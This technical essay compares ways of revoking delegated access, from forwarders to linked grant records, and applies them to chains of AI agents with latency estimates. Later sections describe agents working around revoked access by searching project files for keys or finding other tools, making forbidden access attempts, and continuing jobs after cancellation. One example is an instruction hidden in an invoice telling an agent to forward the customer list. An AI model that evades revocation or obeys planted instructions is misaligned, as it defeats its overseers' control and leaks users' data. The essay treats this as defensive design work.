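Alice could make a single forwarder on her own machine and let the others share the reference to it. Or every grantor could run a forwarder for the next holder, so that Fay's calls pass through Dan's, Ted's, Bob's and Alice's machines. Or Carol's host could extend Redell's table to a network by keeping a record of each grant, linked to the record of the grant it came from. When Fay calls, the host follows the links and refuses the call if any grantor in the chain has revoked their grant.

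The table compares them. Its delay figures use the estimated 30.4 milliseconds for a remote call, 32 milliseconds for each relay, and 0.03 milliseconds for each record the host checks, which is the time of the slowest local decision in *aiAuthZ*. They don't include the time Carol's own work takes.

| | One forwarder, at Alice's machine | A forwarder at every grantor's machine | Linked records at Carol's host |
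|---|---|---|---|
| Who can revoke whom | Alice can cut off everyone together; the others can cut off nobody | Each grantor can cut off the next holder and everyone after | Each grantor can cut off the next holder and everyone after |
| Delay for Fay's call | 62.4 ms | 158.4 ms | About 30.5 ms |
| Delay as the chain grows | Stays the same | Rises by 32 ms per hop | Rises by at most 0.03 ms per hop |
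| Online when Dan passes access to Fay | Dan and Fay, if the reference is a token | Dan and Fay | Dan and Carol's host |
| Online when Fay calls | Alice's machine and Carol's host | Dan's, Ted's, Bob's and Alice's machines, and Carol's host | Carol's host |

A single forwarder is enough if only Alice will need to revoke. Dan can pass a token to Fay while Alice's machine is down, though Fay can't use it until the machine is back up. If the reference is a live connection instead, Fay's machine must reach Alice's before Fay has anything to use.

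With a forwarder on every grantor's machine, nobody has to ask Carol's host for new features or tell it who has shared access with whom. Grantors can also apply their own rules. For example, Bob might let Ted see only the sender and subject of each message. But Fay depends on four other people's machines. If Ted leaves the company and somebody switches his computer off, Dan and Fay lose their access even though nobody decided to revoke it.

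Records at Carol's host give every grantor a switch with almost no delay. The host must store every record (120 for the tree described earlier) and needs limits like Redell's to stop one holder from filling its storage. It also has to be reachable whenever somebody passes access on. Signed certificates remove the need for the host to be reachable then, because Dan can sign one for Fay offline and the host can read the chain from it later. Revoking still requires getting a message to the host, so a grantor who might lose contact needs a dead man's switch there.

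The records can remove privileges, but they can't apply a rule the host doesn't support. If Bob wants to show Ted only senders and subjects and the host has no such option, he can run his own forwarder for that grant. Requests from Ted, Dan and Fay then pass through one extra relay, while everyone else's still take the direct route.

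## Forwarders at every hop of AI agent delegation

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out by calling tools, such as a file editor, a search engine or a company's billing system. Agents hand parts of their work to other agents, which need access too. One request from a user can create a chain of four or five grants of access within minutes, and the user may have seen only the first.

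### How agents get access and pass it on

Suppose Alice, a person, asks an agent called Bob to check last year's invoices, which are in a billing system called Carol. Alice approves Bob's access to Carol through OAuth, a standard that lets a program into a user's account without learning the password, and Bob gets a token. Bob is an orchestrator, an agent that plans the work and starts other agents to do it. Bob starts Ted to handle foreign suppliers, Ted starts Dan to handle one country, and Dan starts Fay, who reads the invoices by calling Carol. Access has made four hops, from Alice to Bob to Ted to Dan to Fay.

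The easiest way for Bob to give Ted access is to copy the token. Fay then gets every permission Alice gave Bob, Carol can't tell the agents apart, and the token can only be cancelled for all of them at once. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, objects to giving sub-agents raw keys or open tool sessions because this gives them more access than they need. It suggests tokens that each holder can restrict further before passing them on. For example, a token might allow an agent only to read a single Google Drive folder. The proposal also recommends disabling tokens along the whole chain if monitoring software detects suspicious behaviour. It includes no measurements.

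According to *Intelligent AI Delegation*, the Model Context Protocol in February 2026 had no layer for rules about who may use a tool and no support for deep delegation chains, and it gave a caller either the whole tool or nothing. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, class the protocol's authorisation rules with OAuth's, since both work on tokens and their scope and neither can revoke a particular delegation. They find a similar gap in the OpenID Foundation's 2025 white paper on identity management for agents. Such work establishes who an agent is and who authorised it, but doesn't define what the agent loses when one of several grantors withdraws.

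Newer designs narrow the token at each hop. An OAuth extension does this through token exchange, but *CAPMAS* (2026) points out that every hop then has to wait for a network request. It instead uses Macaroons, tokens that any holder can restrict offline. In *AIP* (2026), the person or system that starts the chain signs a first block with the permissions, a spending limit, a maximum number of hops and an expiry time. Each agent that delegates adds a signed block that names the recipient, narrows the permissions and states the purpose. These signatures ensure that Fay gets no more permissions than Dan had, but they don't ensure that Dan chose sensibly which ones to pass on. A language model may make that choice, as the survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) notes.

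A narrowed token is revocable only if whoever checks it also checks for revocation. The verifier in *AgentCap* (2026) goes through the chain from the last token to the first, checking the signature, the narrowing and whether anyone has revoked the grant at each hop. This is much like Redell's chain of boxes, but it uses signatures and has no equivalent of his cache, because the verifier rechecks the chain every time.

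### When a gateway is a caretaker

Many companies put a gateway between their agents and their tools. The gateway holds the real credential for Carol, and agents hold only something that lets them call the gateway. The gateway is a caretaker if the agents never see the credential and each grant has its own revocation switch. A gateway can easily meet only the first condition.

*Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway that Alibaba Cloud had run for eight months in five regions. The gateway is a forwarder behind an access control list. It identifies each caller, and that identity determines which tools the caller can see and call. The gateway then presents whatever credential the tool's server expects. If an administrator removes a tool from Bob's identity, Bob loses it for every job, no matter who asked him to do the job, and so do any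 sub-agents that connect under his identity.

The proxy in *Prompts Don't Protect* (2026) controls access to tools by role. A policy file lists the kinds of tools each role may use, and the proxy shows the model only those tools. It checks again when the model makes a call, in case the model has invented a tool's name or picked one up from text that an attacker planted. Changing a role's entry in the file affects every agent with that role.

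PORTICO, a monitor for coding agents, is much closer to a caretaker. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Lingering Authority*, illustrates it with an agent that has to add a timeout setting to one source file and carry the change into a second:

1. The agent starts with access to the first file and its test.
2. When it needs the second file, it asks for access. PORTICO checks the request against rules written for the task.
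3. If the rules allow it, PORTICO creates handles, references that let the agent read and edit that file.
4. When the tests pass, PORTICO cancels the handles and removes them from the actions it offers the model.

PORTICO closes grants based on trusted events, such as the result of a test it ran itself, and ignores the model's claims about those events. The model therefore can't keep a grant open by arguing for it. Reopening a grant takes a new event, such as a person's approval.

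Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that made the same grants at the same moments but never cancelled them. The agent completed its task in all ten runs with each version. It then tried to read the second file again, which PORTICO always refused and the other version always allowed. The refusals only confirm that cancellation works, but the runs also show that it didn't stop the agent from completing its tasks. Starting with narrow access did reduce the number of completed runs. In a larger test, agents completed 161 of 185 runs under PORTICO, against 180 with a fixed list of allowed tools. When they couldn't request more access, they completed only about a fifth.

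In object-capability systems such as Endo, agents can wrap forwarders again and pass them on. The remaining problem is how to show a person what switching off a forwarder will cut off. Miller and Kris Kowal discuss this for Endo's Familiar in the 2026 delegation thread that Karp started. Kowal favours revoking everything further down the chain, which is easier to understand, while Miller wants users to be able to choose. Users of the Familiar give references their own private names, and deleting one name may not end access if another keeps the reference alive. Kowal therefore describes a list of all the local names that lead to a reference, from which users could delete all or only some. He expected both options soon.

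### Four hops and 300 tool calls

Suppose Fay makes 300 calls to Carol, one after another, and each relay adds 15 milliseconds. If every grantor runs a relay, the delay is

4 × 300 × 15 ms = 18 seconds

If Carol's operator instead keeps linked records of the grants behind a single relay, it is

300 × 15 ms = 4.5 seconds

At the speed of the local checks described earlier, checking four records per call adds less than 50 milliseconds to the whole job.

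Fifteen milliseconds is close to a measurement that Li and colleagues report for Alibaba's gateway. The gateway took 2.8 milliseconds per request on average when it didn't keep track of sessions. With sessions, one copy took 4.6 milliseconds, and four copies sharing the load took 16.3. The increase came mainly from requests that reached a copy without the session's details, which that copy then had to fetch from a central store.

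The models take far longer. In the same system, an agent needed 6.2 seconds on average to choose from 15 suggested tools and issue a call. At that rate, 300 calls take about 31 minutes.

| Delay per relay | Relay at every hop | One relay with linked records | Relays at every hop, compared with model time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 ms (Li and colleagues, no sessions) | 3.4 s | 0.8 s | 0.2% |
| 15 ms (assumed) | 18 s | 4.5 s | 1.0% |
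| 16.3 ms (Li and colleagues, sessions, four copies) | 19.5 s | 4.9 s | 1.0% |
| 32 ms (estimated earlier for a relay at another site) | 38.4 s | 9.6 s | 2.1% |

Li and colleagues timed only one gateway, so the figures for four relays are multiplied from that result, not measured on a chain. A chain would also have more slow calls than a single gateway. With four copies of the gateway, the slowest 1% of requests took at least 55.6 milliseconds. If delays at four such relays are independent, about 4% of calls, or 12 of Fay's 300, would be delayed that long at one or more relays.

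Relay delay matters more when the model is faster. *Prompts Don't Protect* estimates, without measuring, that a model typically takes between half a second and 30 seconds per call. At half a second, Fay's models need 150 seconds for all 300 calls, and the relays' 19.5 seconds adds 13%. An agent can also write a script that makes all 300 calls without consulting the model in between, so that the relays add their delay to the tools' own time alone. Through the fastest gateway in *GatewayBench*, a whole tool call took about 0.1 seconds, so the 65 milliseconds from four relays would be noticeable.

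Relays should also keep their connections open. Alibaba's gateway at first made a new connection to the tool server for every call, which turned one request into three. Reusing connections cut the average delay by about half. With sessions, one copy of the gateway used 85% of its processor time at about 100 requests a second. If each agent makes one call every 6.2 seconds, one copy can serve roughly 600 agents, so a busy orchestrator's relay is unlikely to become a bottleneck unless its agents run scripts.

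### Revoking at the second hop

After Fay's 120th call, Bob discovers that Ted has been looking at suppliers outside his task and revokes the grant he made to Ted. With a relay at every hop, Fay's next call passes through Dan's relay and Ted's, then stops at Bob's. Ted, Dan and Fay lose their access, while Bob and Alice keep theirs. The remaining 180 calls never reach Carol. Linked records give the same result, because Carol's gateway finds the broken link when it checks Fay's chain.

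If the agents share one copied token, Bob can't do this. He can ask Alice to cancel the token, but then he loses access as well. A gateway that checks identity can stop Fay alone if she has her own identity, but somebody has to know to stop Dan and Ted too.

The case becomes harder if Dan has a second grantor. Suppose Alice has also authorised another orchestrator, Gus, who gave Dan access to the same invoices. Liu and colleagues treat the grants as a graph *G*, with agents as points and grants as arrows. If reach(*G*) is the set of agents that can be reached from Alice along the arrows, then withdrawing a grant *e* should cut off

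lost(*e*) = reach(*G*) − reach(*G* without *e*)

When Bob withdraws his grant to Ted, only Ted loses access. Dan still has access through Gus, and Fay through Dan. Software that revoked everyone below Ted would cut off Ted, Dan and Fay.

Liu and colleagues tested the rule on 500 recorded runs of workflows built with LangGraph, a toolkit for combining agents. The runs came from 25 combinations of workflow and input, 13 of which had an agent with more than one grantor. In all 320 withdrawals where an agent had another grantor, the rule left that agent working, while the simple cascade cut it off. They designed the workflows themselves, so the test doesn't show how often agents in ordinary use have more than one grantor.

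With forwarders, however, Fay can lose access while Dan keeps his through Gus. If Dan made her forwarder from the reference Ted gave him, her calls stop at Bob's relay. Dan can make her a new one from Gus's reference. This is less convenient than VERA's rule, but it keeps the two jobs separate. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, warn that without this separation, a shared agent could continue cancelled work under someone else's authority. Their protocol requires the system to move each piece of remaining work explicitly to the other grant before the work can continue. Forwarders have the same effect because every call goes through one grant or the other.

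| How access works | Ted | Dan | Fay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relays or linked records | Loses access | Keeps only what Gus gave him | Loses access if hers came through Ted |
| VERA's rule | Loses access | Keeps access | Keeps access |
| Revoke everyone below | Loses access | Loses access | Loses access |
| One copied token, not cancelled | Keeps access | Keeps access | Keeps access |

If Gus withdraws his grant at the same moment as Bob, all three agents should lose access. Software that works out the two withdrawals separately revokes only Ted, because Dan still has access through Gus when Bob's withdrawal is considered alone, and through Ted when Gus's is. Liu and colleagues tested this shortcut on about 40,000 randomly generated cases and found that 21% of the time it failed to revoke at least one agent that should have lost access. Relays avoid the mistake without any calculation, because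 both switches are off and each blocks its own route.

Revocation can also miss agents in other organisations. If Fay runs at a different company, Bob's company may have no record of her. In the LangGraph tests, a cascade limited to one organisation's own agents missed at least one agent in all 880 withdrawals that should have reached another organisation. With relays, Bob doesn't need to know about Fay, because her calls have to come through his relay.

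Services that check grants against their own copies of a revocation list can't enforce a revocation until it reaches them. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026) simulates an attack on a payment agent in a three-level chain, where messages take ten ticks of a simulated clock to arrive. Agents further down the chain kept operating while the revocation was in transit. VERA leaves delivery to other software and doesn't measure the delay. It does measure how long a service takes to check a revocation, which was 46 milliseconds for a graph of 200 agents and 464 for one of 2,000. A service runs this check once per revocation rather than on every tool call.

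### Text in the model's context

A language model works from its context, which contains its instructions, the conversation so far and the results of earlier tool calls. The 120 batches of invoices that Fay has read may still be in her context after Bob uses his switch, and she may have sent summaries to Dan. Santos-Grueiro accepts this limit on revocation. A file's name can stay in the conversation, but the authority to use the file is gone if no call on it can succeed without a new grant.

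Text in a model's context can also influence what it does next. Suppose a dishonest supplier has hidden an instruction to forward the customer list in an invoice that Fay reads. Revoking her access to the invoices doesn't remove the instruction from her context, where it may still affect how she uses her other tools. Whoever runs her can start a new session without the text, and should also check any notes she saved and anything she passed to other agents.

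### Copied credentials

If Bob's instructions contain Carol's real key, he may write it into a script, a settings file or the instructions he gives Ted. Switching off a relay does not disable those copies. Carol's operator has to cancel the key, which interrupts everyone who uses it. This is the main practical reason for a gateway to hold the key without passing it to agents.

Agents can easily copy a forwarder's token, but the grantor can disable every copy by revoking the forwarder. PORTICO's handles give some protection even before revocation. They refer to records on PORTICO's own server and are valid only within one task, so a handle that ends up in an unrelated agent's prompt is useless. An agent also can't pass a handle to a sub-agent working on a different task, and must request a new grant instead.

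### Jobs left running

An agent can start work that carries on without it. Zhu and Wang list tasks given to remote agents, queued messages, scheduled jobs, reservations and credentials passed to others. Cancelling a task, revoking its token or ending the agent's process may each leave some of these active.

A small local test demonstrated the problem. The controller cancelled a job that a worker process had already started. The worker acknowledged the cancellation and then attempted the job's final action, which the system accepted in both runs. Blocking new grants under the old authority made no difference in the one run that tried it. The system refused the action only when it also checked, at the point where the action would take effect, whether the authority was still valid. The actions were harmless records and no outside service took part, so the test shows how the failure happens but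 not how common it is.

Common agent software lacks that final check. *Airlock* (2026) compares the stop controls in several protocols and toolkits. Under the July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol, a program that receives a cancellation doesn't have to stop working. A2A, a protocol for agents to give each other tasks, guarantees only an attempt to cancel and has no command for cancelling everything at once. In Microsoft's Semantic Kernel, agents that have already received their messages keep working. Some toolkits let a programmer add a check before each tool call, but that check runs inside the agent's process, not where the effect happens.

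This favours linked records over relays, which play no further part in a job once they have forwarded the request. If Fay schedules a payment, Carol's gateway could store the grant with it and check the chain again when the payment is due.

### Agents that look for another route

An ordinary program that calls a revoked forwarder gets an error, and usually reports it or stops. An agent may try to work around the error. Fay could try again, ask Dan for a new reference, search the project's files for a key, or find another tool that reaches the same data. Some of this is reasonable, since the network may have failed.

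Santos-Grueiro measured something close to this in a four-episode test. The agent made 84 forbidden attempts when it saw a wide range of actions, most of which PORTICO would refuse, and 67 when it saw only the actions it could currently use. PORTICO blocked all of these attempts. The test was small and counted only attempts that went through PORTICO, not searches for a way around it. But it suggests that a gateway should remove revoked tools from the agent's list as well as refuse calls to them.

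An agent could easily mistake the `null` error from E's caretaker for a bug. A more useful error message would state that the grantor has revoked access, that retrying won't help, and whom to ask if the work still needs doing.

Clear errors can save more time than faster relays. One pointless attempt takes 6.2 seconds, which is as long as the total delay four relays add over about 96 calls. Attempts also multiply along a chain. Fay might try three times before failing. If Dan then replaces her until three agents have failed, and Ted does the same with Dan, Carol's gateway receives 27 useless calls, which take the models nearly three minutes to make.

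### How many switches

A grantor usually knows only the agent it gave access to. *Intelligent AI Delegation* describes this problem in long chains, where the first agent may be unable to watch the third and has to rely on the second one's signed reports. Dan is therefore likely to notice first if Fay goes wrong, and he can use his own switch to stop her without affecting anyone else. Alice can't set up these switches for him in advance because she doesn't know which agents Bob's plan will need.

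Karp says caretakers always work, but he has concerns about their cost, performance, resilience and use of resources. He also sees the same uncertainty as a difficulty, because nobody can prepare the right caretakers while agents are still working out their plans. He adds that an agent might be able to write any caretaker it needs. It would be safer for agents to use a tested one from a library, because a JavaScript caretaker can easily leak methods.

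The strongest reason to use fewer relays is that an agent may exit before the job is done. If Dan's relay runs inside his own process, Fay loses her access when he finishes his part and exits. If the relay keeps running without him, somebody else must take over his switch. The company that runs the agents could solve both problems by running the relays itself and passing Dan's switch up to Ted when Dan exits, but it would then be managing four relays for one job. Alice may also not need so many switches. If all the agents are hers and something goes wrong, she may prefer to stop the whole job, which takes only one switch.

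Because agents come and go, linked records suit them better than relays. With linked records, Dan can still stop Fay, and his record at Carol's gateway remains after he exits. He needs a relay only if he wants a restriction the gateway doesn't offer, or if Carol's operator won't keep records for other people's agents.

Short-lived grants that Dan has to renew, as in Matt Rice's proposal, could replace some of these switches, but an agent can do a lot before a grant expires. Liu and colleagues suggest planning for *v* × (*L* + *d*) operations after a withdrawal, where *v* is the agent's rate of work, *L* is how long a grant stays valid and *d* is how long news of the withdrawal takes to arrive. At one call every 6.2 seconds, with a five-minute grant and a ten-second delay, Fay could make about 50 more calls. Another option is to limit the number of uses. In one scenario in *The Bureaucracy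 of Speed*, an agent performs 100 operations per tick. At that rate, a 60-tick grant could allow 6,000 operations, while a 50-use grant would run out within the first tick. Fay's job would need at least six 50-use grants, and Dan could check her work at each renewal.
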